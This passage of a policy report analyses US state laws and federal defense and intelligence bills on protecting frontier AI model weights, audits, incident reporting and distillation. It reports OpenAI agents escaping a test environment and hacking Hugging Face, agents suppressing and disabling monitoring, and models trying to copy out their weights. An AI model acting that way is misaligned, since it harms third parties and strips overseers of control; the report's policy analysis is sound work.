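Illinois adds an annual audit, also starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The audit is the only routine arrangement in the three states under which an outsider would read the full security section of a framework. The developer may impose its own precautions, such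 as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and take no copies.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework section of the act, and describe any material deviations. A company that promised only strong passwords and background checks could therefore pass if it used both.

The audit report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. If nobody at the company checks who has access to the weights, an auditor might point that out here. But in auditing, internal controls are normally the means by which a company makes sure it follows its rules, so assessing them does not require the auditor to judge whether the rules would prevent theft.

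The required qualifications for auditors are another weak point. An audit firm must have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models", but the text does not mention expertise in computer security. Someone who specializes in testing whether a model will help build a weapon may know little about protecting servers from intruders.

The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois's penalties match New York's and also apply to a developer that skips the audit.

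Under a draft of another Illinois bill, SB 3444, a developer with a suitable safety and security protocol could satisfy part of the bill by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements for AI, or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The European rules would bind a developer under the bill only if it chose them, so the bill would not force a minimum on developers that preferred to comply in another way.

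SB 53 requires no audit, but two California measures from September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with evaluators and auditors of AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in some lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced, would have created a public register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct. In those versions, the bills could have made outside checks more trustworthy, but neither would have required a frontier developer to have its security checked.

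### The three laws compared

| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the security clause start? | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Who is covered? | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Which assets must they protect? | Unreleased model weights | Same | Same |
| What level of protection must they reach? | Whatever their framework promises | Same, but described "in detail" | Whatever their framework promises |
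| Who sets that level? | The developer | The developer; a state office can probably require more disclosure | The developer |
| Who checks it? | No routine outside check; the attorney general can investigate | No routine outside check; the office receives reports and the attorney general can investigate | An independent auditor, every year from 2028, for compliance only |
| What follows a broken framework? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
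| What follows a theft of weights? | A report within 15 days, generally only after death or injury | A report within 72 hours, generally only after death or injury | A report within 72 hours, generally only after death or injury |

### Enforcement so far

Only California's law has been in force long enough for a company to have violated it, and the first public accusation came within six weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that in February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, which the duty to comply with a framework is meant to prevent. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". Nolan wrote that the company could face millions of dollars in fines, but at $1 million per violation the state would have to prove several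 violations.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, state officials first turned to laws other than those on frontier AI. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated August 4, a coalition of state attorneys general told the company that its products posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States". They demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it showed that it could run such tests safely. Alabama then subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether the company had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws, according to the state attorney general's office in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Alabama has no frontier AI law like California's, but any state can use its general consumer law in this way.

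California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging in a statement that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). According to the complaint, the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

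Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights the whole community shares. SB 53 does not appear to be one of the grounds, but it could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and plaintiffs often use it to enforce other statutes.

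Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. They allow a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, and the state is also seeking restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. SB 53 provides only for penalties, though they are larger for each violation. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law, so it would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

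It is also uncertain whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries and did not involve stolen frontier weights, so the most likely category of reportable incident is a model's deception of its developer. The state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and materially increased catastrophic risk. The exemption for tests might not apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit that kind of deception, and this one measured hacking skill. Later events may fit the category better. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in the fall that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

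Another possible claim is that OpenAI broke its own framework, which must cover the risk that models used internally get around oversight. That claim would not require any injury, but it would depend on what OpenAI had promised.

According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is true, the state learned of most of these incidents through an investigation. That would not prove that OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting rule, because many of the incidents may fall outside the rule's narrow definition of a reportable incident.

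In August, a month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

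## What has Congress enacted, and what is moving through the defense and intelligence bills?

Congress has so far legislated on model security only for federal agencies and companies that supply AI to the Defense Department, whereas the state laws apply to every large developer in their jurisdiction. The two provisions closest to a federal security standard are in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 6601 covers guidance from the NSA, and Section 1513 covers requirements for defense contractors.

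### Guidance from the NSA

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and also helps defend the government's most sensitive computer systems. It opened an AI Security Center in 2023, and the defense act for fiscal 2025 gave the center a statutory basis, as Kraus (2026) noted in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Section 6601 adds the new guidance to the center's functions.

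The guidance must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, especially those that do not arise with ordinary software. It must also identify the parts of the supply chain or development process that would help a foreign state build its own advanced AI or compromise American systems if that state gained access to them. It must also offer strategies for detecting, responding to and recovering from attacks. Model weights would presumably fall under the second requirement, although Section 6601 never mentions them.

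The section closely resembles the earlier Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (H.R. 3919 in the House and S. 3202 in the Senate), but most of that bill's detail is missing from the enacted version:

| | Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Foreign states and other highly resourced actors | Foreign states |
| Assets | Models, weights, architectures and core insights | "Advanced artificial intelligence technologies", with no definition |
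| Harm | Theft | Theft and sabotage |
| Contact with developers | The NSA must review industry security documents, interview experts and visit facilities | The NSA may work with companies that volunteer |
| The government's own role | The NSA must identify any levels of security that would need substantial government involvement | No duty |
| Deadlines | A first report within 90 days and a final one within 270 | None |
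| Publication | One version for the public, with an optional classified annex | The NSA chooses the recipients and the level of classification |

The enacted text is better than the bill in one respect, because it covers sabotage. The most important thing Congress dropped was a clause on the government's own role. It would have required the NSA to analyze how the government could help reach the highest levels of security, and to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a "highly secure governmental environment", including staff vetting, security clearances and counterintelligence. Private companies can do little of this work alone, since they cannot issue clearances or run counterintelligence operations. Advice to companies will therefore not produce the strongest defenses if those depend on the government.

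The bill would not have bound developers either. It stated that identifying these security levels would not "authorize or require any regulatory or enforcement action". It had not become law by January 20, 2026, a month after Congress enacted the shorter version.

Section 6601 does not require developers to follow the guidance. The NSA "shall publish" it but has no deadline, and may publish it at a classified level for recipients it chooses. Classification would let the agency describe real foreign operations in detail, but it would also keep the guidance from engineers without clearances, and outsiders might not know it existed.

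The guidance could still gain legal force indirectly. A developer that adopted it in its California framework would have to comply with it, and the Defense Department could borrow from it when writing requirements under Section 1513.

### Security requirements for defense contractors

Section 1513 requires the department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The department must then amend its purchasing regulations, "or take other similar action", so that contractors have to implement the framework's best practices.

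The framework must address insiders, staff training, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Congress defined the protected technology broadly, including weights, source code, training data and the software that developers use to evaluate whether a system is trustworthy. An attacker who could alter that software might hide a flaw from the department. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) described a related tampering risk for military buyers, that someone could poison a model's training data so that the model departs from what commanders intend.

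The department must build on existing rules as far as possible, including its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Under that program, contractors must show that they meet a set level of security before winning certain contracts. Contractors assess themselves at the lowest level, and the government assesses them at the highest. If the department extended the program to frontier models, developers would face a check of their security against a standard they did not write, which no state requires. But the program is meant to protect government information that contractors hold, and the weights of a commercial model belong to its developer, so the department would have to widen the program's purpose as well as add some technical controls.

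Security must be proportional to the risk to national security or foreign policy if someone stole or tampered with the technology. A model that sorts maintenance records would presumably need ordinary business security, while a frontier model with strong hacking skills would need far more. Congress let the department decide how many tiers to create, but protection in the top tier must be "similar to" that of national security systems, which agencies use for purposes such as intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information.

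This is the most demanding security language that Congress has enacted for AI developers, but it doesn't set an exact standard. National security systems range from unclassified military networks to top-secret intelligence databases, and their protections differ. The word "similar" loosens the standard further. A strict reading could require staff with security clearances and isolated networks, which would be hard to combine with a chatbot that answers millions of people over the internet.

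Much of the section's value depends on whether it covers commercial servers when a developer uses the same weights to serve the department and commercial customers. The definition covers "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle" of a system the department acquires, so a literal reading protects those weights wherever the developer keeps them. A narrower reading would do little to prevent theft, because a spy could steal the same weights from a commercial server. But the section also requires the department to tailor its requirements narrowly where practicable, and contractors could argue that the requirements therefore apply only to servers that handle military work.

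The defense secretary must consider the costs and benefits of the requirements, and in particular "weigh the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the security benefits. This is reasonable, because requirements so burdensome that the best developers stopped selling to the military would not improve security. But the section does not specify how to compare a month's delay with a lower chance of theft, so the outcome depends largely on the department's priorities.

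Those priorities favor speed. Kraus quoted the claim in the department's AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and described a new "Barrier Removal Board" that targets anything slowing AI down. But Kraus saw cybersecurity as one area where the Pentagon and Congress seem to agree, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has included AI "employed securely" in the department's idea of responsible AI. The department may well care more about tampering than theft, because a sabotaged model could fail in a military operation, while the harm from stolen commercial weights could fall on anyone.

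The requirements would cover only models the department acquires. If a company sold the department last year's model and kept a stronger one for its own research, the stronger model would be the better target but would not be covered. A company could also avoid the requirements entirely by giving up defense contracts.

The department had to give the congressional defense committees a progress update by June 16, 2026, 180 days after enactment. The law does not require it to publish that update and sets no deadline for the framework or the contracting rule. By contrast, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), a companion provision, gave the department the same 180 days to adopt a security policy for its own use of AI, and until August 31, 2026, to report on its existing practices. That policy must cover "model extraction", or copying a model by querying it, but it governs the department rather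 than developers.

A backlog of open cases in the department's purchasing regulations may delay the contracting rule. Amending those regulations is the main way Section 1513 provides to bind contractors. The House committee's version of the next defense act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), contains a section on the backlog.

### What the 2027 proposals would add

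Several proposals from 2026 would go further on reporting and planning. The table gives the stage that each had reached on the date shown.

| Proposal | Stage | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Senate intelligence bill, S. 4615 | Intelligence Committee reported it to the full Senate | May 20, 2026 |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, S. 4656 | Introduced and sent to the Armed Services Committee | June 2, 2026 |
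| Senate defense bill, S. 4784 | Armed Services Committee reported it to the full Senate | June 15, 2026 |
| Harrigan amendment to the House defense bill | Drafted for the House Rules Committee | June 16, 2026 |
| House defense bill, H.R. 8800 | Passed the House, 219–206 | July 22, 2026 |

The House defense bill's main AI security measures concern the Defense Department's own systems. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in June that the version approved in committee would create a program to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. That version would also create a framework for approving and deploying AI models faster, and a pilot program on tools that automatically monitor data security in AI systems. These measures could reveal weaknesses in a contractor's product, but they would not require the contractor to protect its model weights.

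The Senate's bill, *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (U.S. Senate, 2026), matters here mainly as the Senate's position in negotiations with the House. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed text with the Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its bill.

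**Reporting stolen weights.** The strongest proposal on theft is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate by Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. It would require the Defense Department to add a clause on reporting stolen weights to its contracts with frontier developers, including existing contracts. The defense secretary would decide which models count as frontier models based on their importance to national security, so the bill sets no computing threshold.

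A contractor would have to report a theft of weights to the department within 72 hours of discovering it. Unlike the state laws, this requirement would apply even if nobody had died or been injured. The department would have to pass the report to the NSA's AI Security Center and U.S. Cyber Command, among others, and notify the armed services committees within a week.

The clause would also cover three situations that the state laws handle poorly or not at all:

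- A model tries on its own to copy out its weights, or to break into the systems that hold them.
- A contractor finds credible evidence of an attempted theft, even if the attempt failed.
- A foreign adversary tries to obtain sensitive information through an insider or a covert affiliation.

The bill is broader than Section 1513 in that its reporting duty would apply to incidents involving any model the contractor develops, trains, hosts or provides, including a powerful internal model the department had never bought. A developer with no defense contract would still have no duty to report.

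The reporting deadlines need clearer drafting because two of them could apply to the same flaw. A serious vulnerability that could lead to theft of weights falls under the 72-hour rule, but another clause gives contractors seven days to report a vulnerability that could permit "extraction" of a model. The department would have to issue reporting guidance within 90 days and could use it to clarify which deadline applies.

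The bill does not set a minimum level of security, and its reporting section contains no fines. The department would have to rely on its usual remedies for breach of contract, which can include termination. The bill also contains provisions much more contentious than the reporting duty, including a ban on using AI to select nuclear targets, limits on autonomous weapons, and restrictions on analyzing data about Americans. In California, a security duty was lost when the governor vetoed SB 1047, although he had not objected to that duty. Lawmakers could avoid a repeat by moving only the reporting section into the defense act.

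**Sharing intelligence with developers.** The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would have the NSA's center run a three-year pilot to share threat intelligence with AI companies that serve the military or the intelligence agencies. The center could warn a company that foreign hackers were inside its network, or that a foreign firm was training a model on the outputs of the company's model to copy its abilities, a technique called distillation. This would help because a company may not know which foreign groups are targeting it or how they work.

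To keep the program from becoming regulation, the committee specified that the sharing arrangements "shall not establish standards, requirements, or best practices" for developing or deploying AI. But the NSA could consider a company's security maturity when deciding whether to admit it to the program, so a company that wanted the intelligence might have to improve its defenses first.

Three other sections of the intelligence bill touch on model security:

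- **Testing.** The NSA's center would offer researchers a secure place to test companies' models before release, with the companies' consent, and would share voluntary security guidance based on the results. The text relies on resources from a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and its numbering clashes with the paragraph that Section 6601 added to the same statute, so it probably needs redrafting.
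- **Exports.** At least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of American model weights or advanced AI chips, the director of national intelligence would have to assess the risks, including the risk that the technology would leak onward to China or Russia. This would address weights that leave the country legally, for instance to a foreign data center, and are then less secure.
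- **Flaws that the government finds.** When an agency discovers a software flaw, an interagency process decides whether to warn the maker or keep the flaw secret for spying. The NSA would have to evaluate whether that process can handle flaws in AI systems, including those that allow model theft. The question is awkward for the agency, since a flaw that would help it spy on a foreign developer might also expose an American one.

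Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, drafted the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) for the House defense bill. It would require the Pentagon's chief AI official to "prepare strategies to protect the weights of advanced artificial intelligence systems", along with the core insights needed to build them, from foreign states and other well-resourced adversaries. Unlike Section 6601, it explicitly mentions both the weights and the insights.

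The amendment would also require the official to assess the value of a secure, centralized government project, led by the department, to develop highly advanced AI. Congress left that idea out of Section 6601. The assessment would cover the project's size, staff, chain of command and defenses against Chinese espionage.

Another clause, which could eventually matter more, would require the official to define which AI systems would pose a grave threat if an adversary stole them, and to develop an approach to limiting their spread. As part of this work, the official would have to review how the Energy Department handles "Restricted Data", the legal category for information about nuclear weapons. Such information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company. A similar rule for AI would restrict what developers could publish, whom they could hire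 and where they could store their weights. The amendment would only require a review of the nuclear rules, and Congress would almost certainly need to pass another law before the government could apply anything like them to private developers.

Such an amendment becomes part of the bill only if the Rules Committee allows the House to consider it and members then adopt it.

### Why these provisions travel in the defense act

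Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than six decades, and few other bills reach the president as reliably. A free-standing bill has to compete for committee attention and floor time in both chambers, while a provision in the defense act needs only to survive negotiations over a text that most members already expect to pass. Kraus found that most federal AI legislation enacted since the release of ChatGPT has passed this way, and noted that AI provisions may attract less news coverage in a 1,259-page bill. Congress often includes the annual intelligence bill in the same package, which is how an instruction to the NSA became part of a defense act.

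In December 2025, negotiators kept major cybersecurity and AI provisions in the defense bill but left out a proposal to override state AI laws, despite support for it from President Trump and leading Republicans, according to MeriTalk. The proposal had drawn strong resistance from both parties. Instructions to the NSA and conditions on defense contracts are easier to accept because Congress already oversees the NSA and the government is entitled to set terms for what it buys.

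This also helps explain why the enacted provisions are narrow. A security duty on every frontier developer would give companies without defense contracts a reason to fight the bill, raise questions about its effect on state law, and bring in the committees that handle commerce and technology. Lawmakers can avoid most of those disputes by limiting a provision to guidance or to contractors, but then it does not bind the rest of the industry.

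The 2027 act has had a harder time than usual getting through Congress. The House committee approved its version in June with only 12 votes against, all from Democrats. The full House vote in July split largely along party lines, with six Democrats in favor and seven Republicans opposed, and the Senate was stalled on its own version, MeriTalk reported. If negotiators agree on a final text, they can rewrite or drop any of these AI provisions and add others, including ones that neither chamber has voted on.

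## Why does protecting model weights draw support from both parties?

Bills against AI theft often have sponsors from both parties, even though the House vote on the 2027 defense bill split largely along party lines. Republicans Darin LaHood and John Moolenaar and Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi and Josh Gottheimer introduced the House version of the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have directed the NSA to write security guidance. Republican Todd Young and Democrat Mark Kelly introduced the Senate version.

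Republican and Democratic sponsors gave very similar reasons for their bills. In *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, LaHood accused the Chinese Communist Party of "aggressively targeting" American AI, and Krishnamoorthi predicted that the race to develop and safeguard AI would shape "the balance of global power". Moolenaar called AI "a strategic asset", and Gottheimer wanted to protect American innovation from "espionage and theft". In *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, from Sen. Mark Kelly's office, Young argued that American leadership in technology depends on protecting it. Kelly said "If it's vulnerable, we're vulnerable" because so much of the country's defense and economy already relies on AI.

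Spelled out in full, the national security argument has four steps:

1. Frontier models give a country a strategic advantage.
2. Rival states can steal them and will try.
3. Developers spend too little on preventing theft, because much of the loss would fall on the nation.
4. The government should therefore act.

None of the six sponsors said in these statements that developers underspend on security. Without that claim, the argument supports helping companies and punishing thieves, but it gives Congress little reason to impose duties on the companies.

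### How much of an advantage do the models give?

The best evidence comes from hacking. In April 2026, Georgetown University researcher Lohn told a commission that advises Congress on China that leading models were starting to provide a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn 2026). Lohn noted that the AI company XBow had found more software flaws than any human on a public leaderboard. AI developers also hold lists of thousands of flaws their models have found, so someone who stole a model might get these lists too.

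One objection is that a stolen model would soon be out of date. Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders, but half a year can matter when progress is fast. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the think tank IAPS, cited a British government assessment that frontier capabilities double every four months and that the leading Chinese open-weight models lag by about eight months. By that measure, the American models would be four times as capable.

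Lohn also argued that American companies want the most capable model at almost any cost, while Chinese companies seek wide adoption of cheap models that are good enough for many uses. If Lohn is right, having the best model matters less to China than members of Congress tend to assume, though stolen technology could still help Chinese companies undercut American ones.

### Are rivals stealing models?

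Most of the public evidence concerns distillation, or copying a model's abilities from its outputs. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). In September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since late 2024, MeriTalk reported.

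This evidence supports the case for weight security less than it first appears to. A company can distill a model without access to its weights, so protecting them better would not prevent distillation. The think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that distillation "circumvents these defenses". Even so, Gottheimer's office cited distillation by DeepSeek as background for the NSA bill. The office called the techniques "illegal", but Lohn was not certain that American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit them.

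The House Select Committee on the CCP, which Moolenaar chairs, acknowledged a similar problem with its vocabulary. In *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), the committee accused China of extracting capabilities from American developers "through industrial-scale fraud" and urged the government to treat this as industrial espionage. But it explained that it used "steal" in a "broader strategic sense", covering some conduct that existing law does not clearly reach.

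For the weights themselves, the argument depends more on China's record and motives. Lohn recalled that Chinese hackers took intellectual property from American technology giants in 2009, but did not cite a case of China stealing a frontier model's weights. According to Lohn, China had little reason to steal AI until recently, and its incentives are still mixed. The Chinese government blocks American AI services and may fear that foreign developers have planted hidden triggers in their models. But the incentives are growing because the newest models are useful for hacking and some are not on general sale.

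The lack of a known theft is only weak reassurance, because a developer might not notice a theft and the state laws would seldom require it to report one.

### Do developers spend too little on protection?

Suppose better security would cost a developer $300 million and prevent a theft that would cost the developer $200 million in lost sales and everyone else $1 billion. Paying for the security would leave the developer $100 million worse off but the country as a whole $900 million better off. Economists call the cost to everyone else an externality, a standard reason for regulation.

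Some evidence suggests that developers face this kind of pressure. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that commercial competition raises the risk of a "race to the bottom on safety". The legal journal Just Security published a similar argument, that pressure to release stronger models leaves companies less time to build safeguards. Lohn added that many American developers are young companies with little experience of sophisticated spying, and that their business depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology.

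These arguments are about incentives, and mostly about safety in general. CNAS wrote that American companies "have invested heavily" in protecting weights, which is plausible because the weights are among their most valuable property. A company can invest heavily and still spend less than the national interest would justify. Developers may redact the security sections of their published frameworks, so outsiders have little basis for estimating the size of any shortfall.

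### Why should the government act?

Companies cannot use some defenses, such as sanctions on foreign competitors. IAPS argued that industry's own defenses cannot fully solve the coordination problems that attackers exploit, or make attacks costly enough to deter attackers.

Government help also has limits. Lohn pointed out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would provide much of that help, had suffered layoffs, uncertain leadership and repeated shutdowns.

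Government action can range from offering advice to imposing strict rules, and Lohn favored the stricter end. Lohn described the California and New York laws as making "generic demands for incident reporting and abstract cyber defenses" and called for more specific federal requirements on companies large enough to afford them. Lohn also wanted Congress to demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before it gives them public support, such as financing or regulatory relief. The sponsors of the NSA bill were responding to much the same threat but proposed no requirements for developers.

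### The bills on distillation

Members of both parties have agreed most readily on measures against foreign companies that copy American models. In April 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the House. According to IAPS, the bill would have the Commerce Department identify companies that extract capabilities from American closed models, and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. A panel of officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The president could also impose sanctions that freeze their assets.

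The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act 43–0 on April 22. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated the necessary spending at $35 million through 2031. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill.

Under the bill, American developers could choose whether to share information with the Commerce Department. IAPS warned that antitrust law might deter them from cooperating with one another, since regulators can be suspicious of competitors who coordinate.

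Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed SA 6561, an amendment to the Senate defense bill that would let companies discuss certain AI risks without breaking antitrust law. If OpenAI noticed a suspicious network of accounts, for example, it could warn Google and Anthropic. The text, in the Congressional Record (2026) for July 13, defines "unauthorized access" to AI as including both the "extraction or copying of model weights" and "systematic querying" designed to distill a model. This definition helps determine which risks companies could discuss, but it would not make either act a crime.

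The amendment would also let companies agree to delay a dangerous model if they first notified the attorney general in writing. The attorney general could ask a court to stop companies that abused the exemption. The amendment would not require anyone to improve their security.

The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which here means it was filed for possible consideration, not rejected. The Senate appears not to have voted on it since. On July 23 Schiff and Banks introduced the same idea as a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, led the House version. Latta had already drafted similar text as an amendment to the House defense bill. The House passed the defense bill the day before he introduced the separate one, which suggests that the defense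 bill did not contain the exemption.

The two senators presented their bill somewhat differently. The title of *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, continues with "Combat Chinese Espionage". *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, also mentions "other frontier AI risks" and lists endorsements from the conservative America First Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Google. Some of these supporters may care mainly about Chinese spying, and others about letting companies slow down together.

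The newest proposal is the AI Cyber Defense Act, from Whitesides and Representative Pat Harrigan, the North Carolina Republican who drafted the defense amendment on protecting weights. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, October 22, 2026). Harrigan argued that rivals could stay 6 to 12 months behind the United States for 5 to 10 percent of the cost, then overtake it if the American market faltered. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models.

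### How the Hugging Face break-in changed the debate

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped an isolated research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Before then, lawmakers who worried about model security had mostly pictured a foreign thief breaking into an American company.

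Some precautions, such as blocking unapproved internet connections, would hinder both a spy copying out the weights and an AI agent trying to leave its test environment. But keeping outsiders away from the weights does not restrain a model that the developer itself is running.

After the break-in, lawmakers could also see the developer as a company that may be at fault for its agents' attack on someone else, and not only as a potential victim of spies that Congress could help protect. This makes a legal duty easier to justify. Politico reported that the incident spurred lawmakers to push for mandatory incident reports and for testing before deployment. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who said that powerful AI systems "can go rogue", proposed the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would let the government order a shutdown and fine companies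 up to $20 million a day for violations. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, sought to add language on containing AI to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Gottheimer, who had asked only for NSA guidance in 2025, now joined a Republican in proposing security standards for AI agents.

The break-in sped up this shift but did not start it. Moran had introduced an incident-reporting bill in June, and Lieu and Moran unveiled the kill switch bill only two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so they had probably been working on it already.

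Hansen cited the break-in as a reason to pass the model theft bill, arguing that a longer lead over China would give American companies more time to make their models safe. Whitesides made a similar argument for the AI Cyber Defense Act. The connection is indirect, because a law against distillation would not have kept OpenAI's agents in their test environment. A longer lead over China would also not relieve the pressure American developers face from competing with one another.

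### Where the agreement ends

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Who would have to do something | Stage and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Republicans and Democrats in both chambers | The NSA | Congress enacted a shorter version in December 2025 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Huizenga (R), Moolenaar (R) | The Commerce Department | Committee approved it 43–0, April 22, 2026 |
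| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Schiff (D), Banks (R), Latta (R), Whitesides (D) | Nobody, unless companies choose to cooperate | Introduced, July 23, 2026 |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Harrigan (R), Whitesides (D) | NIST | Sponsors announced it, October 22, 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Large developers | Sponsors unveiled it, July 23, 2026 |
| Liability for hacking by AI agents | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Developers and operators of agents | Proposed in 2026 |

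The dispute over duties is not simply partisan. Every proposal in the table that would impose duties or liability on companies has a sponsor from each party. The model theft bill had only Republican sponsors when it was introduced, but no Democrat on the committee voted against it.

The disagreement is instead within each party. On July 23, the day of the kill switch bill, Lieu and Moran also cosponsored the House version of the Schiff–Banks bill. So did Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who had together released a discussion draft on advanced AI in June. Politico described the two pairs' plans for regulating developers as "very different". A safety group complained that the Obernolte–Trahan draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). All four members supported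 helping companies share information but had not agreed on what to require of them.

The votes support only a limited conclusion about bipartisan support. The 43–0 committee vote is strong evidence of agreement on punishing foreign companies, but it did not concern duties on domestic developers. The U.S. House held no roll-call vote on the NSA bill, and the guidance became law as part of the defense act, which members voted on as a whole.

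Cost probably explains much of this pattern. Guidance and information sharing cost developers little, and developers may even benefit from penalties on Chinese companies. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic called for tighter export controls in response to distillation. The company may be right about the threat, but it would also gain from weaker competitors.

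Agreement does not guarantee quick action either. The Schiff–Banks bill is modeled on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) warned in October that even the 2015 law would expire in December unless Congress renewed it.

### What the national security framing can get wrong

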